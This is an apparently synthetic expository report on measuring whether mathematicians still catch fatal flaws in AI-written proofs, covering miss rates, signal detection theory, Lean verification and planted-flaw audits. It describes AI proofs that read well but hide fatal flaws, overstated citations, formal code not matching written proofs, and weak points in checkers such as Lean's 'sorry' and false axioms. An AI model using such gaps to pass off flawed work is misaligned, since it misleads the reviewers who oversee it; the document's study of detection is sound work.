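# Warning signs that experts are ceasing to catch flawed AI proofs

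## How AI proofs are checked and how checking can fail

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from definitions and established results and logically derives a new statement, the theorem. Until recently, people wrote nearly all proofs, and other people read them to decide whether they were correct. Since 2025, AI systems have begun to write proofs of research-level results, and by late 2026 they were producing them faster than mathematicians could absorb them. Computers can check some of these proofs line by line. Mathematics still depends on expert readers to check the rest, and to answer certain questions about the machine-checked ones. These readers protect mathematics only as long as they find the flaws that matter. It is possible to measure whether they still do, but not by counting the proofs they accept.

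### Proofs, referees and flaws

*Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, a 2019 Vice article about Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives the example of proving that there is no largest integer. The proof takes one line: for any integer n, n + 1 is a larger integer. But research proofs can run to hundreds of pages, skip steps that a specialist can fill in, and rest on earlier papers. Buzzard worried about the earlier papers. A new proof might cite 20 of them, including one with 1,000 pages of dense reasoning, and readers will often trust the long one because a respected senior mathematician has used it. He doubted that anybody had ever known every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

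A referee is an expert whom a journal's editor asks to read a manuscript before publication. The referee follows the argument, works out the skipped steps, questions whatever looks doubtful and recommends a decision. Referees usually don't state how confident they are in their judgment, but one panel did. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* declared themselves "99% sure", as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts. Hales wanted more certainty, so in January 2003 he announced a project to have a computer check the proof. He finished it in August 2014.

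A fatal flaw is an error or gap that leaves the claimed theorem unproved and that a competent reader could not routinely repair. The term describes the proof as it stood, so the theorem may still be true. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true, had a fatal flaw at first. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* notes that a gap turned up in review and that Wiles needed a year to repair it with Richard Taylor.

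A flaw in a proof is repairable if a specialist could fix it and the fix wouldn't need a new review. For example, when presenting Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, people often say that multiplying the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a new prime. This is false, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. But the result always has a prime factor that isn't on the list, which is enough for the proof, so changing one sentence fixes the flaw.

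An error's appearance on the page is a poor guide to whether it can be repaired. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, writes that in his own field, analytic number theory, a single wrong minus sign deep inside a technical argument can invalidate the main result. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the start-up Axiom Math reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and all of the errors were minor and correctable. Published mathematics evidently contains many repairable errors that do little harm, so a raw count of errors is weak evidence that reviewers are failing.

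### Checking by machine

Hales's remedy was formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Most of the recent work uses Lean. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A user writes a statement and then an argument for it. A large part of Lean expands the user's shorthand into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step of the expanded version. Hundreds of contributors maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved results that new proofs can use.

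The kernel checks whether the argument establishes the statement, but not whether the statement means what people take it to mean. The Lean community's guidelines page *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down something complicated, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that merely looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. So in addition to the computer's check of the argument, somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

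The check on the argument also has weak points. Lean lets a user write *sorry* in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that happens to be false, and to detect either, a reviewer has to have Lean list the axioms the proof uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to deceive, and for high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The reviewer writes the bare statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. The kernel itself can have bugs. Mereja mentions one that briefly let through an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. Running several independently written kernels removes much of that risk, but no tool catches a mistake in the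 trusted file.

The checking of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how well the method can work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had matched the theorem against the intended statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the argument. Buzzard, who took part, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians now know the proof is correct without knowing what it is.

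But the formal statement was easy in that case, because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. Many new theorems have no statement in Mathlib. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not formally state most of the theorems that interested him. The libraries have grown a great deal since then, but the guidelines still require an expert to vouch that the formal statement is the right one for anything outside Mathlib.

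For most of Lean's history, people rewrote proofs in it by hand, which was slow. In autoformalization, an AI system does the rewriting. As recently as May 2026, a Meta paper that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks turned out to be full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In early September, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic said people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, which stated the goal. On 9 November, the company said the same job now took 30 hours.

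Formalizing a proof relieves human readers of much of the checking, but they then have to check that the definitions, statements and arguments in the formalization match those in the written proof. For example, a Cambridge team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

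### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, by Kontorovich's count. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard, and in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an unofficial gold for solving five of the six problems. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and other commercial models of the time failed to produce one completely correct solution in a parallel contest. In her experience, chatbots' arguments were usually right on standard topics and "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she asked made the same false assumption about idempotents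 in infinite-dimensional categories, an error that only experts in her field would be likely to notice.

Research problems followed within a year. According to the chronology in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often one distance can recur among points in the plane. On 8 September it released its solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On 26 October it claimed three more results: a proof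 of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the speed of algorithms, and a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the groundwork of particle physics, exists mathematically. OpenAI did not release the Yang–Mills proof, and a committee of five physicists is to decide what happens to it. Alpöge's Riemann proof, which he found with Claude, appeared on 20 November. On 4 December OpenAI announced a disproof of a four-dimensional form of the Poincaré conjecture. Nobody outside the company had verified it when 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reported the announcement.

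Readers often cannot tell which system produced a result. OpenAI's September and October results came from a model that was still not public in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge's announcement did not specify the version of Claude. Someone who has refereed a colleague's work for twenty years knows where that colleague tends to make mistakes, but readers can hardly learn this about a system they cannot use or identify.

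### What an acceptance hides

Suppose a panel of experts accepts 95 of 100 AI proofs and rejects 5. Perhaps five proofs had fatal flaws and the panel caught them all, or perhaps fifteen did and the panel missed ten. The record would look the same in both cases, because it marks both sound proofs and undetected flawed ones as "accepted". Watching the record over time does not help much either, because rejections could fall if the AI systems became better at mathematics or if they became better at producing flawed arguments that read well.

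Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100, nearly all his effort would go to correct ones, and he might still miss the flawed one if its error was subtle. He concedes that more than one in a hundred human papers may well be flawed. But he argues that readers of human papers have learned to use cues such as the quality of the exposition and the handling of edge cases, and that these cues no longer help them tell good papers from bad when one source writes everything.

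Polish may lead readers to accept a flawed AI proof, and a lack of it may lead them to reject a sound one, an error called a false rejection. Some of the October manuscripts were unpolished. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, Infobae reports, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, more than half of the total, but readers can't tell from his forecast which ones are flawed.

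Waiting exposes errors in a proof only if people keep reading it, and meanwhile other mathematicians build on the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, relies partly on waiting. It requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a solution, according to IBTimes Australia. Even if autoformalization soon takes over the checking of proofs, competent readers would still have to check the statements and translations. Quanta Magazine already treats the formalization of all known mathematics as a matter of time, but until somebody formalizes a given paper, its standing depends on whoever read it.

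### Leading and lagging indicators

The key measure is the miss rate, the share of fatally flawed proofs that reviewers accept as correct. The detection threshold is a miss rate, chosen in advance, above which expert review no longer counts as a reliable check. Leading indicators change before the miss rate crosses this threshold, while lagging indicators change only after reviewers have accepted flawed proofs. Leading indicators leave time to act but are easier to misread, since reviewers may slow down or disagree for reasons unrelated to missed flaws. Lagging indicators are based on actual failures, but by the time they change, the false results may already be in use.

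Three measurements can give early warning. In an audit with seeded flaws, an organizer places known errors in proofs and counts how many the reviewers find. Repeated audits can show the miss rate rising before it reaches the threshold. Inter-grader agreement is how often independent graders give the same proof the same verdict, and a fall in it may mean that the proofs have become too hard to judge. Verification time is the number of expert hours spent reaching a verdict on a proof, including hours spent on reviews that end without one.

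The other evidence mostly arrives after acceptance. Repeat review sends accepted proofs to new readers and counts how many they judge flawed. Later formalization exposes errors that readers missed, because the kernel rejects proofs with gaps. Comparing the formal proof with the written one shows whether the kernel checked the same argument that people read. The public record of withdrawn, corrected and already-known results shows which mistakes people eventually noticed, including claims that a theorem was new when it was already in the literature.

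## Defining the miss rate and the detection threshold

The measured miss rate depends on what counts as a flaw, so anyone who chooses the definition after seeing the results can change the rate. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. OSVerify, an AI proof checker that Liu helped to build, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. OpenAI's internal review missed flaws in all eleven papers if every nontrivial mistake counts, but the number might be much smaller if only fatal flaws count, depending on how much fresh checking the repairs needed.

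### Three rates

The next step needs proofs whose true status the organizer knows, for example because somebody planted the flaws. Let *m* be the miss rate and *r* the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound proofs that reviewers reject. People who rely on the literature care more about the accepted-error share, which is the share of accepted proofs that are fatally flawed. It depends on *m*, on *r* and on *f*, the share of flawed proofs among those submitted. Reviewers accept a fraction *m* of the flawed proofs and a fraction 1 − *r* of the sound ones, so

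accepted-error share = *f* × *m* / [*f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)].

Suppose experts review 1,000 proofs by an AI system, 30% of which are flawed. The experts miss 10% of the flawed proofs and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. Only 10% of the next model's proofs are flawed, but the flaws are subtler and the experts miss half of them.

| Per 1,000 proofs | First model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
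| Flawed proofs submitted | 300 | 100 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Sound proofs submitted | 700 | 900 |
| Sound proofs accepted | 665 | 855 |
| All accepted proofs | 695 | 905 |
| Accepted-error share | 4.3% | 5.5% |

The model improved, but the accepted record got worse. The ratio of flawed to sound proofs among the accepted ones is [*f* / (1 − *f*)] × [*m* / (1 − *r*)]. Between the two models, the odds that a submitted proof was flawed fell from 3:7 to 1:9, a factor of about 3.9, while the miss rate rose by a factor of 5. If the miss rate had risen only to 39%, the two changes would have cancelled out.

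The false rejection rate is the share of sound proofs that a judge rejects, which differs from the share of rejections that are mistaken. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts rechecked 29 AI proofs that an AI judge had flagged as wrong and found that three were correct. The judge had compared those three with a longer human proof and treated an extra case in it as a requirement. About 10% of these rejections were therefore mistaken, but the false rejection rate would require dividing by the number of sound proofs. In the worked example, the false rejection rate is 5% for both models, while the share of rejections that are mistaken rises from 35 in 305 (11%) to 45 in 95 (47%).

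The names for these errors vary too. Liu uses "false negative" for a sound proof that the checker rejects. In breast screening a false negative is a missed cancer, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* puts the rate at 20–30%. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares AI graders with human experts on university-level proofs, calls the two errors leniency and harshness.

Some reviews do not settle whether a proof is correct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They distinguish among confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omissions that readers can fill without changing the claim, and checks too shallow to support any judgment. They also point out that finding no error does not verify a proof.

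An audit needs a rule for counting reviews that reviewers abandon. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flawed proofs, reject 60, accept 10 and give up on 30. If only accepted proofs count as misses, their miss rate is 10%. But if a journal publishes the 30 unresolved proofs because nobody found anything wrong, 40 flawed proofs enter the literature. Reviewers can keep a low miss rate while giving up more often, so the organizer should report unfinished reviews next to the miss rate.

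### Ability and strictness

A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so a test that contains only flawed proofs, or that ignores false alarms, can't measure ability. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the best system may have been better at recognizing errors or may only have flagged more. Testing only with sound proofs is no better. *QEDBENCH* cites a 2025 experiment in which AI judges recognized over 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

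Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks such as airport baggage screening. It separates how well people can detect a problem from how readily they report one. Applied to proofs, the theory assumes that each proof arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed proofs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound proofs arouse more than some flawed ones. The reviewer rejects any proof that arouses more suspicion than a certain level, called the criterion.

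Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula for two bell curves of equal width:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(5%) = −1.64. For proofs, the hit rate is 1 − *m* and the false alarm rate is *r*. The usual measure of the criterion, which appears in the neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, becomes

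c = −½ × [z(1 − *m*) + z(*r*)].

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards finding nothing wrong. Psychologists call this bias "conservative", but a mathematician would call the reviewer lenient.

In the worked example, d′ falls from 2.93 to 1.64, so the experts become much worse at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. c also rises from 0.18 to 0.82, even though the experts treat sound proofs exactly as before. It rises because c measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint shifts when flawed proofs begin to look more like sound ones. A rise in c alone therefore doesn't show that the experts have become more lenient.

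Suppose the experts respond by becoming stricter but no more perceptive. With d′ still at 1.64, they could cut their miss rate from 50% to 20% by rejecting 21% of sound proofs instead of 5%. An audit made up only of flawed proofs would show a large improvement. The share of the accepted record that is false would also fall, from 5.5% to 2.7%. But the experts would reject 190 sound proofs per thousand submissions, up from 45.

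Reviewers may also become more lenient without noticing, especially if flawed proofs become rare. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, observers became much more reluctant to report one (a standardized difference of 1.80), while their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, not statistically significant). Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

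Observers in these studies searched for objects in images, which is a very different task from reading a proof. The shift was larger when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, and referees seldom get that feedback. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, so 1.80 may be an overestimate. Still, the finding is a reason to watch for reviewers who accept proofs more readily as AI proofs improve. If they did, their false rejection rate would fall as their miss rate rose. In the worked example, the false rejection rate stays at 5%, so the whole rise in misses counts as lost sensitivity.

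Unfortunately d′ itself can change when only strictness has changed. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners inspect X-ray images of bags, and in one condition told them to flag bags more readily. Their d′ went down. A related measure stayed constant:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)],

with s = 0.6. The number s is the spread of the suspicion that harmless bags arouse, divided by the spread for bags with a prohibited item. A possible reason why s is below 1 is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. The same is surely true of mathematical flaws. If s were 0.6 for proofs, the experts who began rejecting 21% of sound proofs would miss 31% of the flawed ones, not 20%, and their d′ would drop from 1.64 to 1.31 although they were as perceptive as ever.

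A second experiment with 124 security officers gave an estimate of 0.5 for s, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with that value alongside d′. Mathematicians shouldn't borrow this number from baggage screening, but they could estimate their own by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict, because each confidence level can serve as a separate criterion and provide another pair of hit and false alarm rates.

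A simpler method is to compare checkers at the same strictness. Liu measures how many invalid solutions each checker rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. One of the test sets has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to problems that mathematicians took from their current research. A language model judging alone could stay within the limit only by accepting everything, so its miss rate was 100%. A vote among 16 of its judgments lowered the miss rate to 64%, and OSVerify, running on the same model, lowered it to 42%. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, so these results can't be used to estimate the miss rates of the best current checkers. The test set is also so small that a single disputed solution could change the ranking, since rejecting one of the 35 valid solutions is within the limit (2.9%) but rejecting two exceeds it (5.7%).

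### What a threshold has to specify

One way to choose a detection threshold is to decide what accepted-error share mathematicians could tolerate, then solve the earlier formula for *m*. Suppose they could tolerate 2%, and reviewers reject 5% of sound proofs. If 10% of submitted proofs are flawed, reviewers can miss at most 17% of the flawed ones. If 30% are flawed, the limit falls to 4.5%, and if half are flawed, to 1.9%. A flawed share of one half is realistic for hard problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model tested, GPT-5.4, completely solved 49% of research-level problems, and that models rarely declined to offer a solution.

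This calculation relies on an assumed share of flawed submissions, which an organizer cannot determine from the accepted record. The organizer should therefore write down the assumed share with the threshold, and raise the threshold only if separate evidence shows that flawed proofs have become rarer, not just because a better model has appeared.

The threshold must also be specific to a field. *QEDBENCH* compared seven AI graders with human experts and found that the AI graders were far too generous in combinatorics and harsher than the experts when grading complex analysis. Averaging over both fields could make them look well calibrated. Human reviewers may not have the same biases, but there is no reason to assume they are equally good in every field.

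Longer proofs tend to contain more flaws, and reviewers are less likely to find each one. Kontorovich calculates that an argument of 1,000 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, has about a 0.004% chance of being right throughout. Even at 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Reviewers with a fixed number of hours can closely check a smaller fraction of a longer proof. If they have time to check 40 of 400 pages, and the only flaw is equally likely to be on any page, there is a 90% chance that they never check the page it is on.

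Expertise changes the false rejection rate as well as the miss rate. In a study by Schmitt and colleagues, the primary graders had written the questions. Additional graders, who knew the subject less well, marked some of the same answers and sometimes wrongly failed a solution because they didn't know that a result it cited existed and applied. A single detection threshold for "mathematicians" would lump the two groups together.

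Reviewers' tools affect the miss rate, because a reviewer with a good checker may find flaws that neither would find alone. Liu and two coauthors ran twelve rounds of AI checks on a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, and found no error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. A miss rate for experts who have such a tool is a poor guide to the miss rate for experts who don't. File conversion can also alter a verdict. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how automatic PDF extraction created an apparent error in one of OpenAI's August proofs. The software dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The auditors' objection was plausible for the altered formula, but they withdrew it after checking the typeset manuscript.

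Finally, the threshold has to limit how many hours an expert can spend on a proof. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find. A miss rate measured with two-hour readings can't show whether the same experts would have found the flaws in a week.

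As an illustration, a full specification might cover AI-written proofs of 20 to 40 pages in extremal combinatorics. A single reviewer who has published in the area gets 25 hours, a literature search and computer algebra, but no AI checker. The threshold is a miss rate of 10%, with false rejections at or below 5%. The organizer should also state how many flawed proofs the reviewers will see, because a small test can make them look more accurate than they are. Reviewers who miss 20% of flawed proofs on average would still catch every one in a batch of ten about one time in nine.

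### A threshold or a family of curves

A sceptic might say that so many conditions leave no threshold. Miss rates increase gradually as proofs get longer or flaws get subtler. Each field and each kind of reviewer has its own curve, and nothing special happens at 10%.

The miss rate should not be a single number for mathematics as a whole, because that number could change even if reviewers got no better or worse at catching flaws. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of flaws in short proofs and 40% in long ones. The overall miss rate is 16% if 80% of the flawed proofs are short, but 34% if 80% are long.

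But a threshold can still be useful as a fixed level for comparing the curves. Suppose specialists with 25 hours reach a miss rate of 10% at 40 pages this year and at 20 pages next year. The proof length at which they miss 10% of flaws has halved, whether or not 10% is a natural boundary. It matters more that the organizer chooses the level beforehand, because someone who has already seen the curve can pick a level that makes review look either reliable or broken.

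### Tests for an indicator

Measuring the miss rate directly takes many expert hours, so an organizer might instead watch a possible leading indicator that takes less time to measure, such as how long reviews take or how often reviewers disagree. To test whether the indicator changes early enough for someone to act, the organizer can record it alongside the miss rate for several rounds. If the two always change in the same round, the indicator may still save time as a substitute for an audit, but it gives no advance warning.

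A warning sign also has to change because reviewers are becoming less able to tell flawed proofs from sound ones. The number of rejections fails this test. It falls from 305 to 95 per thousand in the worked example, but it would have fallen to 135 even if nothing but the model had changed. The number of errors reviewers report has a similar weakness, since it can rise because reviewers have become stricter.

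The hardest requirement is distinguishing a loss of ability from harder problems or worse writing. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss two assessments of OpenAI's proof of a sharp inequality. Neither confirmed an error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision, because some analytic passages were too compressed to check independently. Poor writing could produce the same disagreement, long hours and unfinished reviews as a proof beyond the reviewers' ability. An organizer could test this by giving one group of reviewers the original proof and a comparable group a version with the missing steps written out. If the second group does much better, the writing was at least part of the problem.

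The organizer can use an anchor set to tell whether reviewers are doing worse because the proofs are harder to check or because the reviewing is weaker. An anchor set is a fixed collection of proofs, already known to be correct or flawed, that reviewers judge again in every round. If reviewers do worse on new proofs but as well as ever on the anchor set, the new proofs have probably become harder to check. If they do worse on both, the reviewers more likely have less time, expertise or patience than before.

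## Planting known flaws to test reviewers

To measure a miss rate, an organizer needs proofs whose flaws are already known. The surest way to get them is to plant one fatal flaw in a sound proof. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested whether their referees notice planted flaws. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which expert mathematicians read AI proofs with planted flaws, so any procedure for mathematics has to borrow from the medical trials and from tests of AI checkers.

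### Running an audit

The organizer starts with AI proofs that experts have already verified as sound. A review that finds no errors is not enough to establish this. Liu describes an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro repaired a major error in the first draft, three further AI reviews found nothing, and then OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. If an organizer had used the manuscript as a sound proof after those three reviews, the audit would have counted a referee's correct rejection as a false one. Formalization is better evidence, but it covers only what is in the code. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the public formalizations of OpenAI's August results don't show that human reviewers independently reconstructed every written proof. The best candidates have been formalized, and at least one specialist has worked through the written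 version.

Next, someone who knows the field adds one fatal flaw to the proof. They record where the flaw is, what the sound version had there and why the theorem no longer follows. One flaw per proof is enough, because reviewers tend to stop once they have found enough to reject the proof. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, a reader recalled reviewing a paper for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) without knowing that the editor had planted eight errors in it. The reviewer listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the authors wanted more. That verdict was correct, even though the reviewer had named only three of the eight errors.

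A second expert then reads the altered proof and checks that the flaw is fatal. The change may not have introduced a flaw at all, just as experts cleared three of the AI proofs in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. The other 26 proofs in that study were wrong, and the model produced correct proofs of all 26 results once it had a summary of the error to avoid. These new proofs don't make the original flaws repairable, since somebody has to check a new proof from the beginning.

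The organizer mixes the altered proofs with untouched ones. It helps to send the altered version of each proof to some reviewers and the original to others. If 30% of reviewers reject the altered version and 25% reject the original, most rejections of the altered version probably had nothing to do with the planted flaw. No reviewer should see both versions or know which one they have received, and the people who score the reports shouldn't know who wrote them.

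Reviewers give a verdict, say where any fatal flaw is and why it is fatal, and log their hours. Without the location and the reason, the organizer can't tell whether a reviewer rejected a flawed proof because of the flaw.

| Report on a proof with a planted flaw | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Rejects the proof and identifies the flaw | Found |
| Rejects the proof for another reason only | Not a miss, but flaw not found |
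| Notices the flaw but accepts the proof as repairable | Miss, with the wrong severity noted |
| Accepts the proof without noticing the flaw | Miss |
| Stops without a verdict | Unfinished |

Reviewers who reject 5% of sound proofs will probably reject a few flawed ones for equally bad reasons. The organizer should therefore report how often reviewers identified the planted flaw as well as how often they missed it. A second expert should check every unexpected objection, because the reviewer may have found a natural flaw, one the AI system made. In that case the original proof wasn't sound either, and the organizer has to rescore the reports on it.

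The last step is a debriefing, in which the organizer tells the reviewers which proofs contained planted flaws and where.

### Choosing realistic flaws

The planted flaws should be of the same general kinds as the mistakes AI systems make on their own. One kind is a false lemma, or a true one that the proof later uses as if it were stronger. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI solution to an olympiad problem. The solution showed that a set of numbers could not contain both d and −d, but later assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second.

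Another kind of flaw to plant is a citation that doesn't support the claim. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that AI systems cite results as if they were stronger than they are, and that crucial mistakes can be buried in tedious calculations. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's referees found citations to papers that did not contain the claimed results, and repeatedly found solutions that treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps.

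A third kind of flaw is to confuse "almost everywhere" with "everywhere". A property holds almost everywhere if the exceptions form a set of measure zero, such as a few isolated points on a line. A proof might establish an inequality between two functions almost everywhere and then apply it at a particular point, which could be an exception. If both functions are continuous, the inequality holds at every point, and a specialist can repair the proof in a sentence. Otherwise the flaw may be fatal, so the second expert has to look at the particular proof, not just the kind of flaw.

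Schmitt and colleagues found that logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common kind. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 40% of its responses, while every other kind of error stayed well below 20%. An audit made up mostly of bad citations would therefore test a skill that reviewers need less often.

The audit should include missing steps as well as false statements. When Litvak tested AI systems on psychology papers, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. Human mathematicians might do better, since filling in skipped steps is part of refereeing, but an audit with only false statements would not test this.

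### Planted errors in medical papers

*Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998) reports one of the first large tests, by William Baxt and colleagues. They invented a drug trial, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 199 who recommended a decision, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions and 15 wanted to accept it. On average, those who recommended rejection had found only 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance had found 17%.

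Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight areas of weakness into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found.

In the largest of the three experiments, run at the BMJ, Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers and sent them to reviewers over several months (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). After the first paper, one group attended a workshop, another received a self-taught course, and a control group got no training. On the second paper, reviewers in the trained groups averaged about three of the nine major errors and those in the control group averaged 2.1. Six months after the training,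 the difference was no longer significant. A later analysis by Schroter and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), reported that all reviewers together found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers.

These numbers are alarming, but we cannot use them as a miss rate for proofs. The BMJ reviewers usually reached the right verdict, with 76% of the control group recommending rejection of the second paper. A paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to find a reason to reject it, while a proof with a single fatal flaw gives only one. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, the average on the first paper, they would find at least one of the nine 95% of the time.

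Checking a proof also differs from reviewing a clinical trial. The BMJ reviewers looked for faults in trial design and reporting, such as biased randomization, and spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A mathematician who spends a week following an argument line by line might do much better. The method is the main thing that carries over to proofs. Two researchers counted the errors reported in each BMJ review without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

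### Altered proofs given to AI checkers

Researchers have tested AI checkers with altered proofs and solutions, but the results are evidence only about machines. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, 2025) changed one line in each of a set of written proofs, for example by reversing an inequality or altering a quantifier. The models' accuracy in finding the error fell sharply as the proofs got longer. The models also flagged errors in unaltered proofs, partly because the collection was noisy. The accuracy figures are out of date because the models are well over a year old. Any audit still needs to include unaltered proofs to expose false alarms.

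*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) gave three AI judges 720 worked solutions. When the researchers changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, the judges accepted almost as many solutions as before. When they changed only the number at the end, acceptance fell by 75, 64 and 20 percentage points. The judge with the smallest drop still accepted 71% of the wrong answers. The other two mostly went by whether the answer agreed with the reasoning before it, and none reliably caught the errors in the steps. These results don't show that mathematicians read this way, but they could take a similar shortcut, since a flawed argument may look more convincing to experts who expect the theorem to be true.

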